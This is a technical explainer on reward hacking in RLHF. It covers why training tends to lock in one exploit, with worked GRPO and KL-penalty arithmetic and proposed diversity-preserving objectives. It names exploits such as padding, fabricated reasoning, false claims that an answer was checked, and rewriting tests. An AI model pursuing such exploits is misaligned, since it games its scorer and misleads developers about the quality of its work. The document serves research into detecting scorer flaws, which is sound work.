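# Why RLHF runs settle on one reward exploit: entropy collapse, early chance and exploration

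## Reward exploits and the ways a policy can narrow

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a single score that predicts those preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some runs replace the reward model with a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade answers, or with a program that checks the final result.

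Any such scorer is an imperfect substitute for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as training that shifts probability towards answers that raise the score while the quality the developers wanted goes down. A kind of answer that scores highly without doing the task well is an *exploit*. Some exploits rely on surface features such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. Others put invented reasoning in front of a guessed answer, take advantage of a particular judge's blind spots or, where the model can run code, rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues trace all of these to compression. A scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. A typical scorer therefore probably has several exploits.

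A single run often shows only one reward exploit. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes two early cases. In one, OpenAI had trained a model too hard against a reward model for summaries, and its summaries followed one template, including misspellings such as "postponees". The other is an anecdote from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. The reward model scored positive sentiment, and every story ended up at a wedding party, however it began, even though many other things are cheerful. This is a problem for anyone who trains against a scorer to find its flaws, because a run that repeats one exploit gives evidence about only one flaw.

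### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The setting in RLHF is simpler than in games or robotics. Lambert describes it as one prompt, one response and one score, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

Every step of a run goes round the same loop. The policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the scorer gives each response a number $r(x,y)$. The training code compares that number with a baseline; the difference is the response's *advantage*, $A$. The update then changes the policy's weights so that responses with positive advantage become more likely and responses with negative advantage less likely. In symbols, the weights $\theta$ move along

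$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, the word or piece of a word that the policy writes at that position. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the token more likely. The sign of the advantage decides whether the step goes that way or the opposite way, and its size decides how far.

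The scorer stays frozen, so an exploit that earns a high score at the first step still earns one at the thousandth. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the now common algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also tried retraining the reward model between rounds on the policy's newer samples, which can correct such exploits.

GRPO takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

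$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When the score applies to the response as a whole, every token in it receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a group of eight. If seven responses score 0.5 and one, an exploit, scores 0.8, the mean is 0.5375 and the standard deviation is about 0.099. The exploit then has an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. The update therefore makes the seven ordinary responses less likely because the exploit scored higher, even though they are no worse than before.

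When one exploit outscores a group of otherwise equal responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantage however large the gap. Had the exploit scored 0.9 instead of 0.8, its advantage would still have been 2.65, because the larger gap increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. If all eight responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group's scores. A response that the policy did not sample has no advantage, so it cannot contribute to the update, however highly the scorer might rate it.

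Most accounts of RLHF add a restraint. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference policy and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference policy produces a certain exploit once in fifty samples and the trained policy produces nothing else, the divergence is at least $\ln 50$, about 3.9. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty subtracts about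 0.2 from the reward, and an exploit can easily add more than that. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

The penalty exists mainly to limit damage from a flawed reward model, which is the reason *DeepSeekMath* gives for it. The paper set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04 and estimated the divergence token by token. Lambert notes that many runs that train models to reason on problems with checkable answers have since dropped the penalty entirely ($\beta = 0$).

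### Low entropy, mode collapse and lock-in

People describe a policy as having "collapsed" or "lost diversity" in at least three situations, and the differences matter a good deal for exploits.

The easiest to measure is a fall in *policy entropy*. At each position in a response the policy has a distribution over possible next tokens, and the entropy of that distribution says how uncertain it is:

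$$H(x, y_{<t}) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The value is 0 when one token is certain and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the policy's overall entropy by averaging this value over all the tokens in its sampled responses. They call a rapid fall in that average during training *entropy collapse*. They trained without a KL penalty on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Most runs in which researchers have studied entropy also used such problems. The findings about entropy may well apply to a policy that is exploiting a judge, but that is an inference.

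A mode is a peak in a distribution, which here means a type of response. *Mode collapse* occurs when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one type of response, although several would score well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this outcome-level collapse to distinguish it from a loss of token entropy.

*Lock-in* is a still narrower condition in which nearly all of a run's reward-exploiting responses use one kind of exploit, and other exploits have become too rare for the update to reinforce them.

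A policy can easily narrow in one of these three ways without narrowing in the others. Suppose a judge gives high marks to strings of random characters, and the policy has learned to answer every prompt with 200 new ones. Each character is a single token, drawn uniformly from a set of 64. The policy's entropy is $\ln 64$, about 4.2, at every position, far above that of a model writing ordinary prose, and no two of its responses are alike. It still has only one kind of response and one exploit, even though a graph of its entropy would look healthy.

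A policy might memorise two quite different answers, each 500 tokens long, and choose between them with equal probability at the first token. Every later token is then fixed. Its average entropy is 0.69 divided by 500, or about 0.0014 nats per token, which any monitoring tool would flag as a collapse. But each answer still appears in half the samples, so the update can still compare them.

Lock-in can also happen without mode collapse. If 90% of a run's responses are ordinary and the other 10% all use the same exploit, the run has locked in, but the policy still produces two kinds of response. A policy that gives the same sound answer every time has collapsed without exploiting anything. Detecting lock-in requires a person to judge which responses count as the same exploit, because that judgment can't be made by a formula over tokens.

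### The debate of 2022

The term "mode collapse" came into discussion of language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which borrowed it from work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator that tends to fall back on a few outputs. The post mainly discussed text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that answered the question "are bugs real?" with nearly the same paragraph each time and strongly preferred 97 as a random number. The original title blamed RLHF. Later that month janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because the model had not been through RLHF. A commenter there pointed to OpenAI's description of its method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated seven out of seven. In March 2023 a reply titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*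 tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Another commenter found the newer model far more repetitive when writing poetry, and objected to plotting next-token entropy because, in Christiano's example, the wording might vary as much as ever even though the text still ended up at a wedding. These models are now several generations old, but the dispute established that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model too, so narrow output alone is weak evidence that a reward caused it. The summary template and the wedding parties, by contrast, did come from optimising against a reward model.

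### One prompt with two exploits

A small example makes the question about lock-in precise enough to answer by calculation. It has one prompt, a frozen judge, and a policy that starts with three kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Share of samples at the start | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| Exploit A | 2% | 0.8 |
| Exploit B | 0.5% | 0.9 |

Exploit A might be heavy padding and exploit B a false claim that somebody has already checked the answer, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what they are. Neither does the task well. The average reward at the start is 0.508, and relative to that average both exploits have a positive advantage and ordinary answers have a very slightly negative one. Early training should therefore make both exploits more likely whenever they are sampled. A is sampled four times as often as B, but B gets a higher reward.

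Which of the two exploits will the run end on, and will the other still appear in the samples by then? Four causes could explain why a run ends on one of them.

- The objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective is often itself concentrated on one kind of response.
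- Chance. The policy learns from a finite number of samples, and one exploit may happen to appear in the early groups while the other does not.
- Starting frequency. A has a fourfold head start before any training takes place.
- Falling entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, summarises experiments on mathematics problems in which policy entropy dropped sharply during training. If the same happens in a run that exploits its judge, the policy may stop sampling the rarer exploit before the update has had much occasion to reinforce it.

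## Why the training objective favours one exploit

A run could end on one exploit even if training went perfectly, with unlimited samples and a policy that could represent any distribution. The KL-penalised objective has a single best policy, and simple algebra gives its exact mix of responses in the example with exploits A and B.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

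$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing by their total, $Z$, turns it into one:

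$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It gives each response its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

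Comparing two responses removes $Z$ and leaves the formula at the centre of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The first term is the head start that one response had before training. The second is the reward gap, measured in units of $\beta$.

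When two exploits earn the same reward, the second term is zero and the optimum keeps their starting ratio. If B scored 0.8 like A, the optimum would contain four As for every B, whatever the value of $\beta$. A weaker penalty would move probability from ordinary answers to the exploits without changing the ratio of A to B.

A small difference in reward can make one response far more likely than another. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that if two responses start equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, the better one becomes $e^{100}$ times more likely, a factor they print as $2.6 \times 10^{43}$. A judge will rarely score two exploits within a thousandth of each other, so with a penalty that weak the optimum is nearly always a single kind of response.

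In the running example, ordinary answers score 0.5, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.9. The optimum then looks like this:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Ordinary answers | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.072 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A and B are equally likely at $\beta = 0.1/\ln 4$, or about 0.072, where B's reward advantage cancels A's fourfold higher starting probability. B, the higher-scoring exploit, is more common than the more familiar A only when $\beta$ is below this value. The table treats each kind of response as a single response, which doesn't affect the result because the formula multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor.

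GX-Chen and colleagues checked the swap in a simulation with a policy over 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference policy made the higher-reward group less likely. The formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.132 for the swap, and in the simulation the trained policy switched which group it favoured between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving $\beta$. GRPO changes that scale by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group. In the group of eight from the previous section, this turned a raw reward gap of 0.3 into an advantage gap of about 3. For an update from that group, a $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore acts roughly like 0.005 on the raw rewards, which is well inside the range where B gets nearly all the probability.

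### Non-zero probability is a weak guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. The paper trains a generator to write faulty reasoning steps that a reward model will accept, while the reward model learns to catch them. It proves that if the reference policy gives every possible output some probability, the optimal policy does too, because neither $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ nor the exponential can be zero. It concludes from this that the generator cannot collapse onto a few outputs.

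The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At $\beta = 0.01$, exploit A makes up about one sample in 5,500 at the optimum, so a long run would still sample it occasionally. At $\beta = 0.001$, its share is about $1.5 \times 10^{-43}$, and no run will sample it.

Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the coefficient approaches zero. They set theirs to 0.01 and added an entropy bonus with the same coefficient, which doubles the denominator in the exponent to 0.02. Their generator earns a reward of 1 for an error that the reward model accepts and 0 for one that it detects. An error that works 90% of the time therefore earns 0.1 more reward on average than one that works 80% of the time, and the optimum favours it by a factor of $e^5$, about 150, on top of any difference in starting frequency. The weaker error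 would still appear in a large sample, but rarely. Their reward model also keeps learning, so unlike a frozen judge, it may stop accepting the favoured error.

### Training with no penalty, and judges that only accept or reject

When $\beta$ is zero, as in many recent reasoning runs, the objective is just the average reward. A policy maximises it by always giving the top-scoring response, which in the running example uses exploit B. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome *distribution collapse*.

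Their remedy is the KL penalty. They show that it turns training into a form of Bayesian updating, in which the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) restates the argument and claims that the penalty avoids distribution collapse. This is true in that the posterior is never a single response, but its variety depends on $\beta$, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the example's posterior is hard to tell apart from the collapsed policy.

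Many judges return only "accept" or "reject", so every accepted response ties for the top reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without a KL penalty, all mixtures of accepted responses then score equally under the objective. A policy that always repeats one accepted answer earns the same reward of 1 as a policy that keeps the full variety. Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy with all rejected responses removed and the rest kept in their original proportions.

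Suppose a binary judge accepted both A and B and rejected ordinary answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would use an exploit in 99.8% of samples, but it would still use A four times as often as B, so it would not have locked in to one exploit. Lock-in with binary judges therefore needs a further cause.

Dymetman suggests that the limited capacity of real models may explain the loss of variety. A language model writes one token at a time, and it can easily learn to reproduce one accepted sequence. To reproduce every accepted sequence in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices at every position, and a given network cannot represent every filtered model. When $\beta$ is small, a slightly higher acceptance rate outweighs any loss of variety. Training therefore moves towards policies that repeat a few reliably accepted sequences.

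Dymetman illustrates this with responses of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot apply the rule directly. At $\beta = 0.2$ the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, while the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six accepted sequences. At $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy put 97% on 000 alone. A policy with the same limitation could have come much closer to the filtered model. The pattern was the same for eight random starting models.

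Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed at small $\beta$, because the steep early gains in acceptance pushed it towards a single sequence first. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty made the collapse much milder.

Dymetman calls the capacity argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and a setting with 27 possible responses is much simpler than a language model. If the argument carries over to reward hacking, runs should tend to settle on exploits that a policy can reproduce reliably. They would favour a stock phrase that works on every prompt over an exploit that needs new invented details each time, even if the judge accepted both equally often.

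### How training on average reward widens a lead

The optimum describes where training would end up. Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path instead. They argue that maximising average reward makes collapse inevitable even with equal rewards and no sampling noise. Their model policy chooses among a few outcomes, with one adjustable number (a *logit*) for each, and follows the exact gradient in continuous time. The log-ratio of outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

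$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the outcome's current probability and $A_i$ its advantage. The probability appears because the policy can only learn from an outcome as often as it produces it.

In the running example, A begins with an advantage of 0.292 and B with 0.392. Multiplying each advantage by the response's starting frequency gives about 0.0058 for A and 0.0020 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows at first, even though B scores higher and is the best response when there is no penalty.

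The effect is large even when the rewards are equal. If A and B both score 0.8 and A starts out four times as common as B, solving the equations shows that A is about 180 times as common by the time ordinary answers have fallen to 1% of samples. B's share is still close to its original 0.5%, and A has taken nearly everything the ordinary answers lost. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 4 to 1.

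Sinha and colleagues claim more than this equation supports. They say the leading outcome's ratio to the others grows exponentially, but with equal rewards the growth slows as ordinary answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero. They also say that entropy bonuses and KL penalties leave the equation unchanged so long as the objective is still expected return. But either one adds a term to the objective, and the KL term pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. The equation is therefore a good guide only to runs with little or no penalty.

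In one experiment on a grid, two destinations gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training, then went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. Failure to discover the other destination therefore cannot explain the collapse.

### Objectives that keep several kinds of response

If the objective is part of the problem, developers can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all high-scoring responses tie at the optimum. It adds a few steps to each batch:

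1. Set a threshold for a good score, either a fixed value or an upper percentile of the batch.
2. Among the responses above it, choose as the anchor $z$ the one that the reference policy makes most likely.
3. Replace the reward of every response $y$ above the threshold with $r(z) + \beta\,[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and update the policy as usual.

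The added term is larger for rarer responses and exactly cancels the anchor's higher starting probability. In the running example, with $\beta = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.75, A is the anchor. The reward for B falls slightly, to $0.8 + 0.05 \ln 4$, or about 0.869. The optimum changes from 4% ordinary answers, 34% A and 62% B to 6% ordinary answers, 47% A and 47% B.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to output a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, while many MARA runs produced both in nearly equal numbers. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely at the start, but some settled on 2. At the optimum, the more likely of two equally rewarded answers never becomes the less likely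 one, so the runs that settled on 2 probably did so because of chance in sampling.

Another of their tests is closer to reward hacking because it used an imperfect scorer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended user requests against one reward model, then scored the results with a different one. MARA reached a training reward of 15.3 to 15.4, about the same as the 15.6 for RLOO, a standard algorithm similar to GRPO. On the second reward model, MARA scored higher, with 1.45 to 1.60 against 1.28 for RLOO and 1.32 for GRPO, and standard errors of about 0.1. This hints that MARA relied less on the peculiarities of the first reward model. But nobody checked the responses for exploits, and the two reward models could share a flaw.

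Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, removes the weighting by frequency. The training code sorts a group's responses into outcomes, counts each outcome's share of the group and divides each reward by that share. If a group of eight contains six As and two Bs, all scoring 0.8, ordinary GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, so the rewards don't change the policy. After scaling, each A is worth about 1.07 and each B 3.2, so the update favours the rarer exploit. In theory, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example with no KL penalty, that means 23% ordinary answers, 36% A and 41% B.

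The gains in their experiments are large. They trained Gemma-3 4B, another small open-weight model, on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured what fraction of those solutions each policy could produce. The fraction rose from 16% under GRPO to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions.

The method suits these puzzles because a program can check whether two answers are the same solution, but there is no such check for free text. If the code counted every distinct text as its own outcome, each response in a typical group would have the same one-eighth share, and the scaling would have no effect. To preserve several exploits, someone would have to specify which responses use the same one. MARA avoids this step by using the probability of each individual response, but its equal shares then apply to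 texts rather than exploits. An exploit with a million wordings would therefore get far more total probability than one with a single fixed wording.

*Distribution matching* gives the policy an explicit target distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, build a target for each group of samples, with each response's share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ for a chosen constant $\alpha$. They then measure how the policy divides its probability among the same responses, correcting for length, and add the squared difference between the target and policy distributions to the usual GRPO loss. On optimisation problems such as finding short routes, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a strong baseline when the problems were posed as text, and from 38.4% to 43.1% when they were posed as images. Solution quality could improve without the policy producing more kinds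 of solution.

Li and colleagues attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that standard training minimises. They argue that minimising this *reverse* KL concentrates the policy on a single mode, while minimising the *forward* KL, with the two distributions exchanged, would make it cover every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that the shape of the target matters more because a flexible enough policy can match a varied target by minimising either KL. They also derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, this optimum is far more concentrated on one exploit than the optimum for the usual penalty. It has 24% ordinary answers, 2% A and 74% B, compared with 59%, 24% and 17%.

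Li and colleagues match a new target rather than reverse the penalty, so this does not refute their method. But their target is still exponential in the reward, so a small $\alpha$ would concentrate it just as a small $\beta$ does. The target also covers only the responses in the group. Results for other matching methods are mixed. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, an earlier method called FlowRL recovered fewer solutions than GRPO on two of the three kinds of puzzle.

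### When some of the high-scoring responses are exploits

All of these methods treat a high score as a sign that a response is worth keeping, and exploits have high scores by definition. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity can preserve undesirable kinds of response if they receive high rewards. In the running example at $\beta = 0.05$, MARA lowers the combined share of exploits only from 96% to 94% and divides it evenly between A and B. The policy would be no more useful than before, but someone testing the judge would see both flaws in one run.

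Whether equal shares improve the answers depends on how many of the high-scoring kinds are exploits. Suppose a judge scores one exploit at 0.9 and three sound kinds of answer at 0.85, and the starting policy produces all four equally often. At $\beta = 0.01$, the usual optimal policy produces the exploit 98% of the time, and equal shares would cut that to 25%. If instead the answer scored at 0.9 is sound and the other three are exploits, equal shares would raise the exploits' total share from 2% to 75%.

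Some diversity methods guard against rewarding low-quality outputs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a language model to answer each prompt in six different modes, warns that a policy can satisfy a reward for diversity alone with irrelevant, malformed or padded text. Its method therefore credits diversity only when a response's reward-model score passes a threshold, and it adds explicit penalties for reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025) similarly restricts its diversity bonus for image generators to high-quality samples. Such a threshold excludes low-scoring outputs but not those that fool the reward model, because they score highly.

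*TMPO* (2026), also about image generators, goes further and proposes covering all high-reward modes as a remedy for reward hacking. In a toy experiment, GRPO collapsed onto one such mode despite a KL penalty, while the new objective covered them all. However, the hacking it targets is the overuse of a few compositions and styles. If some high-reward modes come from scorer errors, covering every mode would spread the hacking across more exploits without removing it.

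A direct test would be to train twice against a frozen judge with several known exploits, once with the usual objective and once with MARA or inverse probability scaling, and count the exploits that the model still produces at the end of each run. No such experiment seems to have been published, but the literature on diversity is large and one could easily have been missed.

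## How early sampling luck gives one exploit a lead

A real run may stop far from the optimum of its objective. It learns from a few hundred samples per step, ends after hundreds or thousands of steps, and updates only on responses that the policy happened to generate. Reinforcing a response makes the policy more likely to generate it again, and each repeat is reinforced in turn. An exploit that turns up in the first few batches can therefore build a lead over another that would have scored as well or better.

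### Luck in an urn

Pólya's urn is the standard model of this feedback. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Neither colour has any advantage, but red's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws matter most. The first moves red's share from a half to a third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

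If the urn starts with four balls for exploit A and one for exploit B, the same ratio as in the running example, A's long-run share averages 80%, but B ends up with more than half in one urn out of 16. If it starts with 400 balls for A and 100 for B, B almost never ends up with more than half. Luck matters more when each addition is larger relative to what the urn already holds. In training, this relative size corresponds to the learning rate and the number of samples per update.

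In the urn, the average share stays at its starting value no matter how many draws there are. But without a KL penalty, a policy's updates widen the leader's advantage even on average. The log-ratio equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* implies this when the rewards are equal.

### The running example with exact gradients

To see what happens without luck, suppose that every step used infinitely many samples and that there were no KL penalty. Under the ordinary *softmax policy gradient*, which the log-ratio equation describes, A's logit at first grows about three times as fast as B's, because the policy produces A four times as often. Solving the equations numerically gives the rest of the path:

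| Time (1 = when A reaches half of all samples) | Ordinary answers | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| about 4.5 | 0.7% | 98% | 1% |
| about 15 | under 1% | about 50% | about 50% |

B's share rises to 3% and then falls to 1%, even though its advantage is positive throughout, because A's logit grows faster. Once ordinary answers are nearly gone, the average reward is close to 0.8, and A has almost no advantage left. B then slowly catches up. A run that stopped during the long period when A dominates would seem to have settled permanently on A, even though A is worse than B under the objective.

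The *natural policy gradient* instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, rather than the logits. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives its exact update for a softmax policy as $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ the list of rewards. A response's current probability no longer affects how fast its logit grows. The log-ratio of B to A rises at a constant rate of 0.1, the difference in their rewards, so A's lead shrinks from the first step.

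After time $t$, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{rt}$, which is also the KL-penalised optimum for $\beta = 1/t$. The table of optima in the previous section therefore also shows how the policy changes over time. A and B have equal shares of samples at $t \approx 13.9$, and B's share rises to 62% at $t = 20$ and over 99.9% at $t = 100$.

### Groups of eight

At the starting frequencies, 82% of GRPO groups of eight contain only ordinary answers, so the scores within each of these groups are equal and the advantages are zero. Exploit A is missing from 85% of groups and exploit B from 96%. A step of 256 samples, or 32 groups, contains about five As and just over one B on average, and 28% of steps contain no B.

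B's higher reward also has little effect early in GRPO training. When a group contains only one exploit sample, dividing by the standard deviation gives that sample the same advantage whether it is A or B. B's extra reward affects the update only in groups that contain both exploits, about one group in 190. Early growth therefore depends almost entirely on how often each exploit appears, and A's logit grows about four times as fast as B's, rather than three times.

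Chance rarely overcomes a head start of that size. B outnumbers A in only about 3% of first steps. But if both exploits had started at 0.5%, one would have appeared without the other in 40% of first steps. Even then, a single step usually changes the policy only slightly. Luck matters most when the steps are large, or when one exploit becomes much more common after just a few rewarded samples.

### How quickly an algorithm commits

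Missing B for one step does little harm if the policy samples it later. Mei and colleagues therefore ask whether an algorithm might never sample the better action again. They imagine that the policy happens to choose the same action $a$ at every step, and measure how quickly its probability approaches 1. Their *committal rate* for an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$\kappa(\mathcal{A}, a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[1 - \pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}.$$

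The rate is 1 if the probability left for all other actions shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. The softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1, and the natural policy gradient has an infinite rate.

If $1 - \pi_t(a)$ shrinks like $1/t^p$, the policy has a nonzero chance of choosing $a$ at every step only if $p$ is greater than 1. That chance is the product of all the $\pi_t(a)$, which is above zero only if the values of $1 - \pi_t(a)$ add up to a finite number. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually, but with $1/t^2$ the sum is finite and it may never do so.

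Now suppose that each draw from the urn doubles the number of balls of the drawn colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, there is about a 42% chance that every draw, forever, will be the same colour. The sampled natural gradient has a similar effect, because adding at least a fixed amount to a logit multiplies that action's weight by at least a fixed factor.

Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. They show that the sampled natural gradient fails this test and has a positive probability of ending up on any action. It can get stuck on A, even though the exact version would have moved steadily towards B. They also prove that, without outside information about which action is best, an algorithm can't both be certain of reaching that action and have any chance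 of settling on a single action faster than $1/t$. In their view, this explains why PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms related to the natural gradient, give such different results with different random seeds.

A low committal rate doesn't ensure success, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero. GRPO also has a rate of zero in this idealised setting, because if all eight responses in a group are As with the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Sampling only A therefore can't raise its probability all the way to 1, but a policy that already samples B only once in a million responses is unlikely to find it again.

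### What the baseline changes

Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward to make updates less noisy. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the choice of baseline also affects which policy a run settles on. They compared baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes noise, so the updates were equally noisy.

One of their tests had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that initially chose them about 0.6%, 12% and 87.5% of the time. They ran the natural policy gradient 15 times with each baseline. Some runs settled on the action with reward 0.7 when they used the low baseline, or even the least noisy one. Every run settled on the best action when the baseline was the high one or the policy's average reward.

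A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just tried. In a simple test with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues fixed the baseline at −1, so even the action with reward 0 was reinforced. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the share that ended on that action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. In a small grid with several rooms, low baselines also made policies less random sooner and often left them stuck on poor routes.

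GRPO's group mean estimates the policy's average reward, which is one of the safer baselines in these tests. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using the true average as the baseline lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. As the policy concentrates on one action, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so that action's advantage shrinks towards zero.

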